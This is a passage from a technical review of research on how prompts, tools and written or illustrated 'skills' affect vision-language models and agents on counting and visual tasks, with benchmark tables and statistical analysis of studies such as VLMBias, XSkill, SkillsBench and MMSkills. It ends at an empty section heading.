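Asking again helps only if the model's errors vary between attempts. In the five repeated runs of VLMBias, 17.89% of the answers were right. If all questions had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the model would have answered 1 − (1 − 0.1789)⁵, or 63%, of the questions correctly at least once. It did so for only 26.55%. Most errors were tied to particular images, and the model repeated them in every run.

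Giving the models a normal picture for comparison did not help either. The researchers showed five models an ordinary animal next to the copy with an extra leg and asked whether both had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" only 11.76% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Part of this may be a general tendency to answer "yes", which is why Alzahrani and colleagues left yes-or-no questions out of their counting test, CounterCount.

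More reasoning had a modest effect too. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched on reasoning in four open models, accuracy on altered images rose by an average of 3.8 points. In VLMBias, o3 did no reasoning on 36.1% of questions. When models did reason, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. But the models chose how long to reason, so they may have reasoned longest on the hardest questions.

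### Warning that the picture may be unusual

A slightly more specific instruction tells the model what kind of error to expect. Alzahrani and colleagues told models that "some images are digitally altered, so counts may be unrealistic" and asked them to count only what they saw. Mean accuracy on altered images rose from 49.5% to 53.8%, and the share of habitual answers fell by 4.8 percentage points. The warning had little effect on ordinary pictures, so it did not make models over-report oddities. With the same warning, people scored 97.8%, almost the same as without it.

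Wording can also lower accuracy. Vo and colleagues normally avoid naming the subject of a picture in their questions. When they named it, for example by changing "this puzzle" to "this Sudoku puzzle", the mean accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini fell by 4.75 points. On chess pieces, o4-mini dropped from 44.10% to 15.62%. The animal questions showed no such drop, but both models already scored close to zero on them. Naming the subject made almost no difference in CounterCount, so the drop may be limited to certain subjects.

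### Why "Count the legs" works better than "How many legs"

The two Molmo models can point at objects and count the points. They pointed far more often when a question began with "Count" than when it asked "How many", and their accuracy was 15.8 percentage points higher with "Count".

Vo and colleagues explain that training taught these models to point when a prompt contains certain trigger phrases. "Count" is evidently one such phrase. It sets off a procedure the model already has, without asking for more care or adding information about the picture. In five commercial models that lack this pointing procedure, the same change of wording raised accuracy by only 1.20 points, so "Count" has little effect by itself.

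Pointing is very effective for counting legs. Molmo-72B was correct 90.11% of the time when it pointed, compared with 48.90% across all the animal questions. The model chose when to point, so these may have been easier questions. However, the much smaller Moondream-2B scored 74.36% on the same task using a counting function that always points, so selective pointing can't explain its score. Pointing worked poorly on some other tasks. The smaller Molmo model scored 7.83% on chess pieces when it pointed, compared with 24.31% overall, and Moondream got none of the patterned grids right.

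Describing the procedure in words helped little when Vo and colleagues tested it. They told the five commercial models to locate each leg individually, count the legs one by one, and then give the number. Mean accuracy on animals rose from 2.12% to 2.80%, and o4-mini's accuracy fell from 0.18% to zero. Molmo does almost exactly what the instruction describes, but it gives a position in the image for each leg and then counts the positions. A model that only writes "first leg, second leg, third leg, fourth leg" can produce the whole list from the learned association between pumas and four legs.

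### Examples and hints

A prompt can also include examples of correct answers. Before each animal question, Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini and GPT-4.1 two labelled pictures, one of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal. In a second version, they added to the labels that someone had verified the number. A third version also included a hint that the animal in the question had "an unusual number of legs".

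| Prompt | o4-mini: correct | o4-mini: habitual answer | GPT-4.1: correct | GPT-4.1: habitual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.18% | 97.25% | 9.52% | 79.67% |
| Two labelled examples | 1.84% | 80.51% | 25.27% | 70.70% |
| Examples with "verified" labels | 2.57% | 77.94% | 23.81% | 72.53% |
| "Verified" labels and the hint | 8.30% | 13.04% | 60.81% | 30.40% |

In some responses, o4-mini disputed the labels. The hint finally stopped it from giving the usual number, but about 79% of its answers were then neither the usual number nor the right one.

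GPT-4.1's much higher score of 60.81% may not come from counting either. Of the 91 animals in the test, 68 had five legs, and so did one of the two examples. A model that always answered "five" because of the hint would have scored about 75% without looking at the legs. In ordinary use, only someone who already knew the picture was odd could give the hint.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, argue that the examples in VLMBias did little because they were too few and their answers too similar. Their own tests used up to 32 examples on five tasks, including counting legs, naming the colour of an animal and naming the shape of a traffic sign. Where possible, each answer appeared equally often among the examples, so a model could not score well by copying the most common one. The examples also mixed ordinary and altered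 pictures.

With 16 examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B rose by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The smaller Qwen3-VL-32B gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Both models did well on ordinary pictures without examples, so they already understood the question and the answer format, and the examples must have changed something else. Models of similar size from four other families also improved, but Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters benefited less.

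Wang and colleagues describe the change as a shift between ways of answering. If s stands for one way of answering, such as recalling the usual number of legs or counting the visible ones, then

p(answer | image, question, examples) = Σₛ p(answer | image, question, s) × p(s | image, question, examples)

Suppose a model is right about altered pictures 80% of the time when it answers by counting, and never when it answers from memory. If examples lead it to count 70% of the time instead of 30%, its accuracy rises from 24% to 56%. If its counting were right only 20% of the time, the same shift would raise its accuracy from 6% to 14%.

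The results fit this account. Examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. On plain drawings of 8 to 16 shapes, where the model had no usual number to recall, examples did not consistently help and sometimes lowered accuracy. The account also explains why Qwen3-VL-32B gained 32.6 points when counting legs on altered animals but lost 7.0 on ordinary ones, where recalling the usual number is more reliable than counting.

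Wang and colleagues also tested whether recognising the subject causes some of the errors. They gave Qwen3-VL-32B no examples and blocked the visual tokens that most clearly encoded the expected answer or the subject associated with it, such as "peacock". Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on counting and 15.0 on colour. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped less on every task.

These gains came without any tool calls, so a model can rely more on the image without checking anything in the sense used here. The method needs labelled pictures for the same kind of question, which someone with one question about a taxi is unlikely to have. Including many images in the prompt also makes the model slower and more expensive to run.

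### What the laboratories advise

Anthropic's advice has moved from prompting Claude to pay attention to giving it tools. Its 2024 guide *Best practices for using vision with Claude* (Albert, 2024) included a prompt for counting dogs, which Willison (2024) quoted in his blog post *Anthropic cookbook*. The prompt told Claude that it had "perfect vision" and paid great attention to detail, and asked it to think step by step. In a later Anthropic guide, *Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail*, Yasser and Abrams (2025) write that when a detail is too small at the resolution Claude receives, "no amount of prompting recovers it". They recommend a tool that crops and magnifies a region when Claude requests it.

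Google tells developers that Gemini 3 Flash zooms in on small details automatically but that they should ask for code explicitly in other tasks. One of its suggested prompts is "Write code to count the number of gears". Doshi made the same distinction at the feature's launch, and listed calculations on an image's contents among the tasks that still needed prompting. So the wording of a prompt matters most for operations that training has not made automatic. In the sample prompts of its robotics guide, Google asks the model to zoom and crop when looking for compostable objects, but doesn't specify a method for reading a circuit board.

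This advice fits the Molmo results, but it is unclear how much explicit wording helps. The improvement Doshi reported came from turning on code execution, so it does not show whether naming the operation helps on its own.

### Which instructions change what the model does

"Be careful" and "double-check" don't specify an operation, so a model without tools can satisfy them by repeating its answer. "Write code to count the gears" does, and it leaves code and a result in the record, so a reader can see whether the agent did it. The model must also be able to carry out the steps and get something new to work from, such as coordinates, a crop or a pixel value, since the locate-then-count prompt shows that describing steps is not enough. Worked examples are a partial exception, because they change how the model uses the image it already has.

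In the taxi example, a model without tools would probably have answered "red" again if asked to double-check. An instruction to crop the area behind the second "GOOD" and print its average colour would be much harder to satisfy without running code. But whoever writes that instruction already knows that the colour needs measuring, which is what the agent failed to recognise.

A request for care could change the procedure when an agent has tools. For example, an agent with a code interpreter might respond to "double-check" by enlarging the picture. Vo and colleagues tested that instruction only on models that had to answer from the image they had already encoded. Their experiment with tools used only the plain counting questions, so it does not show how often an agent would respond this way.

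## Do injected workflows make agents check more and answer better?

XSkill is a stronger test of written guidance than a request to double-check, because its agents have tools and receive a whole procedure instead of one sentence. Jiang and colleagues found that this guidance usually raised accuracy, but their data are much less informative about whether it made agents check more often.

### How XSkill writes its guidance

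XSkill divides the work between a model that answers questions with tools and a model that manages the stored guidance. The same model can fill both roles. For each benchmark, the answering model first attempts 100 training tasks four times each, and the managing model turns the 400 runs into guidance.

It begins by summarising the four runs on each task. It receives the question, the correct answer, the text of the runs and the images the agent saw, so a summary can record, for example, that the agent rotated a photograph because it was upside down. It also extracts pieces of workflow and reusable code from successful runs, replacing task details with placeholders.

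The managing model then compares good runs with bad ones and records what made the difference, adding or revising up to four experiences per task. Some of the published experiences prescribe checks, such as comparing a printed total with the sum of its parts. Under another, the agent should trust close inspection of the image over a tool's caption, text recognition or object detection when they conflict.

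To keep the bank of experiences small, XSkill gives each entry an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. When a new experience scores above 0.70 against existing ones, the managing model merges them into one entry. It prunes the bank when there are more than 120 entries. The workflow pieces go into a single skill document, which it condenses once the document passes 1,000 words.

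For each test task, the managing model uses the question and image to split the task into two or three subtasks, then writes a search query for each. XSkill retrieves the three experiences most similar to each query. The managing model rewrites these experiences to fit the image, adds them to the skill, and cuts whatever seems irrelevant. The agent receives the result as optional reference material.

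As in the taxi case, some of the benefit may come from the model that adapts the guidance rather than from the stored text. On VisualToolBench, a test of visual tasks that need several tools, XSkill raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 5.14 percentage points. Leaving out the adaptation lowered accuracy by 1.52 points, less than a third of that gain.

### Accuracy with and without the guidance

The table shows Average@4, the mean success rate over four runs of each task, first for agents with tools but no guidance and then for the same agents with XSkill. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash used guidance from their own runs, while GPT-5-mini and o4-mini used guidance from Gemini 3 Flash's runs.

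| Model | VisualToolBench | TIR-Bench | MMSearch-Plus | AgentVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.35% → 30.49% | 28.38% → 33.12% | 21.56% → 27.96% | 20.18% → 22.94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.94% → 46.50% | 32.37% → 47.75% | 39.57% → 43.72% | 20.64% → 23.39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.30% → 24.53% | 23.50% → 28.25% | 14.22% → 16.11% | 20.41% → 23.85% |
| o4-mini | 19.63% → 25.00% | 24.62% → 30.25% | 15.88% → 17.30% | 18.12% → 22.32% |

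MMSearch-Plus tests web search with images and text. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) describes TIR-Bench as covering 13 kinds of task in which an agent has to process images while it reasons. Jiang and colleagues kept the five kinds that suited their tools, including mazes, instrument readings and text recognition.

XSkill did better in all 16 comparisons, but the gains vary widely. Gemini 3 Flash gained 15.38 points on TIR-Bench, and no other gain exceeded 6.40. GPT-5-mini's gain on VisualToolBench amounts to two more correct runs out of 856.

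Some of these differences could be chance. The standard error of a success rate p over n independent observations is √(p(1 − p)/n). VisualToolBench has 214 test tasks with four runs each. At a success rate of 25%, the standard error is 1.5 points if all 856 runs are independent, and 3.0 points if the four runs of a task always agree. Runs of the same task do tend to agree, since unguided Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 40.65% of the tasks at least once, while independent runs with a success rate of 25.35% would have solved 69%. A reasonable estimate of the standard error is therefore about 2.5 points for each score.

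The standard error of the difference between two scores also depends on whether the same tasks are hard for both agents. It would be about 3.5 points if the guided and unguided results were unrelated, and could be as low as 1.4 points if each task stayed about as hard as before. The 5.14-point gain is between 1.5 and 3.7 standard errors, so the evidence for it is decent but not conclusive. Gemini 3 Flash's gain on TIR-Bench is more than three standard errors even if the two scores are unrelated and the four runs of a task always agree. These estimates leave out variation from building the guidance. Another 100 training tasks might have produced a better or worse skill.

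Results from another team make chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. In *VisualCoding*, Liu, Jin and Li (2026) ran XSkill on newer models to compare it with their own system, so they had no obvious reason to favor it. Scores rose on all four benchmarks with both Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which used guidance learned from Pro. Pro rose from 62.9% to 68.9% on 746 TIR-Bench questions and from 66.8% to 71.7% on average across the four benchmarks. Flash-Lite rose from 39.0% to 48.7% on TIR-Bench and from 43.4% to 53.8% on average.

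Neither comparison includes an agent that received the guidance but had no tools. Testing one would show how much of the gain came from better reasoning about the picture and how much depended on running code.

### More calls without more right answers

Jiang and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Flash's guidance to two open models and counted their tool calls per task.

| Model and benchmark | Calls per task | Average@4 | Pass@4 |
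|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, VisualToolBench | 3.82 → 5.12 | 11.80% → 11.52% | 19.62% → 20.56% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VisualToolBench | 2.65 → 4.19 | 11.09% → 10.28% | 18.69% → 19.43% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, MMSearch-Plus | 3.83 → 4.15 | 8.76% → 10.43% | 14.69% → 21.80% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMSearch-Plus | 2.88 → 4.18 | 9.95% → 13.10% | 19.91% → 24.17% |

On VisualToolBench, the larger model made 34% more calls and the smaller one 58% more, but average accuracy fell for both. Both declines are well within sampling error, so the guidance may have made no difference to accuracy there. Jiang and colleagues suggest that borrowed guidance can interfere with weaker models' normal tool use, but that more exploration gives them more chances to succeed at least once. Pass@4, the share of tasks solved in at least one of four runs, rose by only about two tasks on VisualToolBench, which is weak support for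 this explanation. The rise on MMSearch-Plus is more convincing.

The Flash-Lite results show that a weaker model can benefit from a stronger one's guidance. The type of problem the guidance addresses may matter more than the model's size, because better instructions can get an agent to use the tools it has but cannot replace missing ones. Zhou and colleagues used a coding agent to edit the system prompt, tool descriptions and output messages of their agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, and kept edits that did well in repeated tests. Accuracy rose by 4.1 and 3.7 points on two benchmarks where they had diagnosed most failures as fixable with better instructions. It fell by 0.5 and 1.0 points on two others, where most failures required a new tool. Building such tools raised accuracy on those two by 8.2 and 4.5 points.

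### What skills and experiences each did

Jiang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on VisualToolBench with each of the two kinds of guidance alone, to separate their effects. The table also shows how the model divided its tool calls. The small remainder are visits to web pages.

| Guidance | Average@4 | Code's share of calls | Web search's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.35% | 66.63% | 31.70% |
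| Skills only | 27.45% | 65.96% | 31.10% |
| Experiences only | 26.64% | 74.49% | 22.03% |
| Both | 30.49% | 76.97% | 21.12% |

Skills alone barely changed the mix of tools, while experiences shifted it from web search towards code. On MMSearch-Plus, experiences alone raised code's share from 6.18% to 13.21%. Skills are longer and include code templates, but experiences may have affected the choice of tool more because each one names the situation in which to act, which is closer to advice about when to use a tool.

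Skills seem to have helped the agent use its tools correctly. The share of tool calls that failed was 29.9% (168 calls) with experiences only and 15.3% (95 calls) with skills only. Syntax errors fell from 114 to 71, and calls with the wrong tool name fell from 16 to 2.

These percentages imply about 562 calls with experiences only and 621 with skills only. If the table describes the same runs, about 419 of the calls with experiences only and 410 of those with skills only were code calls. Syntax errors therefore fell from roughly 27% to 17% of code calls, so the shift between code and search does not explain the improvement. However, this compares two kinds of guidance, so it does not show how much skills reduced errors compared with no guidance.

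The accuracy gains are harder to interpret. Skills alone added 2.10 points and experiences alone 1.29, but the two together added 5.14. The excess of 1.75 points over the sum is within sampling error, though it makes sense that choosing a suitable tool and using it correctly would reinforce each other. When Jiang and colleagues kept the experiences but removed the component that merges and prunes them, accuracy fell to 26.40%, about a point below the agent with no experiences. That difference is also small, but it suggests that a cluttered bank of experiences may be worse than none.

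### How many runs made no call?

In the taxi case, the guidance led the agent to run code instead of answering directly. Measuring this effect across runs would require the share of runs without any tool call, with and without guidance. The paper's text and tables do not report that share, and it cannot be inferred from a change in code's share of calls.

Suppose an agent answers 70 of 100 questions without calling a tool. In each of the other 30 runs, it makes two code calls and one search, so code accounts for 67% of its calls. Guidance then leads it to make three code calls and one search in each of those 30 runs. Code's share rises to 75%, about the change that Jiang and colleagues found, but the agent still answers 70 questions without calling a tool.

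The published error counts do not show whether direct answers were common or rare, because Jiang and colleagues do not say how many runs the counts cover. If they cover all 856 test runs, the agent averaged roughly 0.66 calls per run with experiences only and 0.73 with skills only, so at least 34% and 27% of runs, respectively, contained no call. If they cover one run per task, the averages are roughly 2.6 and 2.9 calls, and almost every run could have contained one.

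The average number of tool calls for the Qwen models has the same limitation, because it can rise when runs that already used tools use them more.

Because XSkill's guidance is optional, an agent may ignore it and answer directly. *RewardHarness* (2026) describes a system that judges edited images and revises its own library of skills and tools. At the 60th revision, it added a stricter kind of guidance, a skill that requires tool calls. An agent that obeys this rule should call tools more often, but it won't necessarily check more often.

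### From a good procedure to a right answer

Liu and colleagues measured how much accuracy an agent loses when it carries out a good procedure itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to solve particular families of visual tasks, such as mazes, and revised them after testing them on labelled examples. The researchers then gave the programs to the agent in different forms. The last row shows their full system, which returns a program's answer directly whenever the question falls within the program's tested scope.

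| What the agent received | TIR-Bench | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Tools but no program | 62.9% | 37.2% |
| The program rewritten as text | 69.4% | 44.4% |
| The program as code it could call | 73.2% | 44.9% |
| The program's result | 75.5% | 45.5% |
| Nothing, because the program answered directly | 76.3% | 47.1% |

The text version is the closest to an injected skill, and it helped considerably on both TIR-Bench and MIRA, another test of visual reasoning. But on TIR-Bench it produced about 51 fewer right answers out of 746 than running the programs directly. Giving the agent callable code cut this shortfall to about 23 answers, and giving it the result cut it to 6. Most of the shortfall therefore arose before the agent had a result, when it had to write the code or decide whether to run it.

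Runs with XSkill and similar systems show that an agent can call a tool and mention the procedure but still leave the decisive step to visual impression. In one jigsaw task, the agent used code to measure how well the edges of the pieces matched, but arranged the pieces by hand instead of searching for the best overall layout. In a maze, the injected skill included an instruction to avoid the blue wall cells, but the agent described a route through a wall.

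The agent sometimes overruled a program's correct result. On the 268 TIR-Bench questions where it received a program's result, it changed 10 correct results into wrong answers and corrected 4 wrong ones. On 71 MIRA questions, it changed seven correct results into wrong answers and corrected one wrong result. Overruling the code did more harm than good here, unlike in the taxi run where the agent was right to disregard the code's answer of "blue". In this experiment the agent had no tools for a second measurement, so when it disagreed with the code, it had to rely on its own reading of the image.

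### Skills that include pictures

A text skill can include a step to confirm that the correct window is open, but the agent has to work out what that window looks like. In *VISUALSKILL*, Jiang, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding screenshots to the skill helps. Their agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, operates desktop programs through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

They built one skill per program from its manual, then added notes and screenshots that other agents collected by exploring it. For each topic, a single model call produced two versions, one with pictures and one that described the pictures in words. Both versions cover the same procedures, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the pictures, though the wording also differs.

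The agent scored 0.303 without a skill, 0.373 with the text version and 0.456 with the pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores weight eight groups of tasks equally, although the groups range from 6 to 38 tasks. Solving two of the six tasks in the image editor GIMP instead of one therefore accounts for a quarter of the gain from pictures. If each of the 177 tasks counts equally, the scores are about 0.324, 0.409 and 0.481, and the text adds slightly more than the pictures do.

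Jiang, An and colleagues say the pictures helped the agent recognise controls and verify the state of the screen after each action. In one example, the text version described a "Save" button at the bottom of a dialog, but the agent clicked the title bar and closed the program. They base the verification claim on a qualitative analysis of such cases. Their scores measure only how much of each task the agent completed.

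They did measure how often the agent consulted the skill. In training tasks with a word processor, when a tool returned text and pictures together, the agent opened the skill in every run, received 7.9 pictures per task, and typically last consulted the skill around step 10. When the agent had to open each file separately, it still consulted the skill in 92.6% of runs, but it viewed only 0.8 pictures per task and usually stopped consulting it after the first step or two. Scores with separate files were 2.8 to 4.0 points lower on three programs. In another test, the open model Qwen3.5-397B did no better with the illustrated skill than with none, and it produced malformed tool calls, possibly because the pictures took up too much of its context.

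Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MMSkills*, deal with that problem by having the agent consult the pictures in a separate, temporary context. Each skill contains a procedure, reference pictures, and cards that describe when the procedure applies and what the screen should look like once it has worked. In the temporary context, a model compares these with the current screen and returns a short plan that includes something to verify. The table gives success rates on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

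| Model | No skill | Text-only skill | Skill with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.08% | 40.76% | 50.11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.65% | 40.27% | 47.97% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34.98% | 39.66% | 46.59% |
| GLM-5V | 28.71% | 36.61% | 38.51% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.34% | 28.57% | 39.17% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.78% | 14.93% | 25.40% |

The text-only skill lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, but the drop may be due to chance, since a score on about 360 tasks has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points. All six models scored highest with the skill that included pictures. The pictures may not account for the whole gain, because that version also includes the cards, and removing either one reduced the gains.

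Agents also used the illustrated skills more often. Qwen3-VL-235B consulted one in 65.28% of tasks, compared with 37.50% for the text-only version. It averaged 9.87 steps, compared with 15.22 without a skill, and exact repeats of an action fell from 21.8% to 6.2%. These figures suggest that the agent took fewer unproductive steps. They do not show whether it did the checks in its plan or would have changed course if the screen had looked wrong.

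Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Should Go Beyond Text*, come closest to building a check into the procedure. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro count objects in photographs. It gave 458 right answers out of 486 (94.24%) without a skill and 452 (93.00%) with written instructions for counting. In a third version, the model had to give a position for each object, and the system drew the positions on the image and returned it to the model. The model then gave 472 right answers (97.12%), a significant improvement over the written instructions (p = 0.003).

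Xu and colleagues present this as evidence that visual skills work better than textual ones, but the added part of this skill is a set of written rules. Following those rules produces a new image, with marks that can reveal an object that was missed or counted twice. The plain instructions gave the model nothing new to look at, and neither did Vo and colleagues' prompt to locate each leg before counting.

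In a second experiment, a diagram of how to mark buttons and icons helped Qwen3-VL-32B locate them on a screen. For icons, accuracy was 86.4% without a skill, 88.1% with text and 91.1% with the diagram, though the last difference could be chance (p = 0.067). The diagram shows the model what to aim for but gives it no feedback that could correct its answer.

Both experiments measure only the final answers. The marked images from the counting task could also be used to measure checking, by recording how often the model adds, moves or removes a mark after seeing where the earlier ones landed.

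## Do agents open and follow the skills they are given?

XSkill puts its guidance directly in the prompt, but most coding agents see only a skill's name and description until they open it. A skill delivered this way can improve an answer only if its procedure suits the task and the agent notices that it applies, opens it and follows it.

Losses at each step compound. Suppose an agent opens a gauge-reading skill in 70% of runs and measures the needle in 60% of those runs. The skill then leads to a measurement in only 42% of all runs (0.7 × 0.6), and some of those measurements will be wrong.

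Nearly all the research on whether agents open and follow skills concerns agents that write code, analyse data or produce documents. None of it tests agents on short questions about photographs, so any conclusion about visual checking is an inference.

### How often agents open skills

The more skills a job needs, the more likely an agent is to miss one. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Skill Roulette* that an agent with a 0.6 chance of opening each of four skills will open all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). This assumes that the decisions are independent and that the agent gets no second chance.

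The 0.6 is an illustration, because Lee and colleagues published their plan before collecting data. They intend to run 20,400 trials with two models in four harnesses. They will vary the skill's name and description, the number of other skills, the wording of the task, and how strongly the instructions push the agent to use skills. Most conditions get only ten trials per task, so the opening rates of two conditions must differ by at least 40 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

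Two other groups have measured how often agents open skills. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired 79 skills from public repositories with 177 tasks and recorded whether the agent opened the relevant skill. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted the runs in which an agent opened at least one of the skills supplied for the task. The table shows the seven models that both groups tested, none of which is among the newest. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness, Codex is OpenAI's, and OpenHands is open source.

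| Model | Han and colleagues, Claude Code | Han and colleagues, Codex | Li and colleagues, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 96.6% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 88.1% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | 83.6% | 74.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 83.3% | 86.4% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.7% | 70.6% | 57.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.4% | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.4% | 65.0% | 69.3% |

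Across all 18 combinations of model and harness in SkillsBench, the rate ranged from 99.2% for GPT-5.5 in Codex to 46.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands.

The opening rate, like the tool-call rate, depends on more than the model. GLM 5.1 opened skills more than twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code on the same tasks. The tasks and skills matter too, since Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code opened skills in 96.6% of runs for Han and colleagues but 68.2% for Li and colleagues. This variation may be why Li and colleagues conclude that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck, while Han and colleagues conclude that it is the main gap.

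In a further experiment in Codex, Han and colleagues put the full text of the skill in the agent's initial instructions. Agents then used the relevant skill more often, especially those running the models that had most often overlooked it. Use rose most for skills with abstract names, such as "tdd", and rose little or fell for those with descriptive names. A skill author who can't control the harness can still choose a descriptive name, such as "read-analog-gauge".

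Increasing the number of installed skills from one to ten made agents open the right one less often, but increasing it further to 30 changed little. In most failures, the agent opened no skill at all, and it rarely opened a wrong one.

Skipping a skill is sometimes reasonable. The SkillsBench figures imply that Kimi K2.6 passed about 50% of the runs where it opened none of the supplied skills, well above the 33% it passed without skills. It may have skipped them mostly on tasks it could already do. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands passed only about 34% of such runs, the same as without skills, compared with 69% of the runs where it opened one. Models can also open skills needlessly. Han and colleagues found that, on 53 tasks that resembled a skill's topic but did not require its procedure, the models that used skills best elsewhere tended to open them most often.

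### Following a skill after opening it

Han and colleagues also checked whether each run completed the steps that the skill prescribed but the task did not mention. After opening the skill, the best models completed 63.8% of these steps on average. When agents used a skill either way, putting its full text in the prompt barely changed how well they followed it. XSkill's method therefore removes the need to open a skill, but agents would probably still fail to follow parts of it.

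GLM 5.1 in Claude Code met 63.8% of the requirements in the third of runs where it opened the skill, but this figure overstates the skill's influence because agents met some requirements without reading it. GLM 5.1 met 45.5% over all runs, so it must have met about 37% in the runs where it didn't open the skill. If the tasks in the two groups of runs were similar, opening the skill added about 27 points.

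Agents followed skills for processing files, querying databases and analysing data more closely than skills for business analysis or software architecture, which involve open-ended planning. A skill for reading gauges would resemble the first kind, since it names specific operations. But an average adherence score can hide the most important omission. An agent could follow most of the procedure, cropping the dial and finding both ends of the scale, but then estimate the needle's position by eye instead of measuring it.

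Following only part of a skill may be worse than not having one. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which an agent had opened the skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. Agents completed less of the task than they did without skills when they followed the skill poorly, and more when they followed it closely. The suggested reason is that an agent commits to an unfamiliar method and doesn't finish it. However, a run that goes wrong for another reason will also leave steps undone, so poor following may be partly a result of failure.

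### How much curated skills help

SkillsBench gives the strongest evidence that skills can improve results. Each of its 87 tasks comes with skills that Li and colleagues vetted and with automatic tests of the agent's output. The skills must apply to a class of problems without containing the answer, and the task never says which skill to use. Li and colleagues ran every task three times with the skills and three times without them for each of the 18 combinations of model and harness.

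The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points, although 13 tasks got worse on average. On those tasks, the skill tended to prescribe either a heavy procedure that replaced a simpler approach or software that the agent couldn't debug.

The average gain is probably larger than a typical user would see. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by their own quality rating, and they rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

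The same skill can also suit one agent and not another. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the SkillsBench tasks with three models in three harnesses. On 37% of the tasks, the supplied skills raised the pass rate in some of the nine model-harness combinations and lowered it in others. Some of these reversals would happen by chance, but the run records also show agents struggling to carry out the recommended procedures.

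In three combinations, Li and colleagues had one agent study the task and write skills without solving it, then gave those skills to a fresh agent. These model-written skills lowered pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using no skills, while curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. In 10 of the 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined in Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, the second agent never looked at the skills.

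When agents did use skills, they could inherit a mistake. One self-written skill for computing the mass of a scanned object stated that the scan was in millimetres and included a conversion. In both runs examined, the agent ran the supplied script without questioning it and submitted a mass off by a factor of 1,000. Nothing in the run indicated a problem. The units were arguably unclear, since Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too.

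These results don't contradict XSkill's gains from model-written guidance, because that guidance drew on finished runs and correct answers, while the skill writers in SkillsBench had only the task and its files.

### When the skill is in every prompt

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, got a much less favourable result. They tested 31 public skills for web development on 50 projects of 20 tasks each. They matched skills to projects by hand and put the text of the matching skill in every prompt. The share of tasks solved within two attempts fell for all four models, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, though the smallest drop could be due to chance. Token use rose by 72% to 91% for three models and by 394% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose baseline was low because of its early failures without a skill.

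The losses were clearest on easy tasks, where all four models did significantly worse. In one project, a test failed because a heading and a button both contained the words "Create Blog". Without a skill, the model renamed the button "Submit" on its second attempt and passed. With a skill that included an instruction to name buttons after their action, it chose "Create Blog Post" and failed again. A visual skill could cause similar failures if it led a model to replace a correct first impression with a poorly placed measurement.

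A skill can change results through what it recommends or simply by making the prompt longer. To separate these effects, Yang and Fan added a length-matched control, in which the prompt contains an irrelevant skill within 5% of the same length. The total effect then splits into two parts:

matching skill − no skill = (irrelevant skill − no skill) + (matching skill − irrelevant skill)

The first part estimates the effect of length and the second the effect of content. The table gives both in percentage points.

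| Model | Total | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

For Sonnet and Qwen, most of the loss came from adding any skill at all, so a shorter skill might help. For the other two models, the advice itself seems to have been the problem. The differences are small, and Sonnet's overall score without a skill varied by 4.4 points between repeated runs. The control is also imperfect, because an irrelevant skill's content can mislead a model, in addition to its length being a distraction.

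SkillsBench lacks such a control, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and so do XSkill's main comparisons. Studies of visual skills need one because even an irrelevant skill might change how an agent handles an image. A page of instructions that mentions Python could prompt the agent to run code, whatever procedure they describe. In the taxi case, the control would be an equally long skill about, say, extracting figures from financial tables. If the agent also ran code and answered "purple" with that skill, the colour procedure would not explain the improvement. For an illustrated skill, the control should include irrelevant pictures that take up the same number of visual tokens.

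### Separating a skill's value from the cost of finding it

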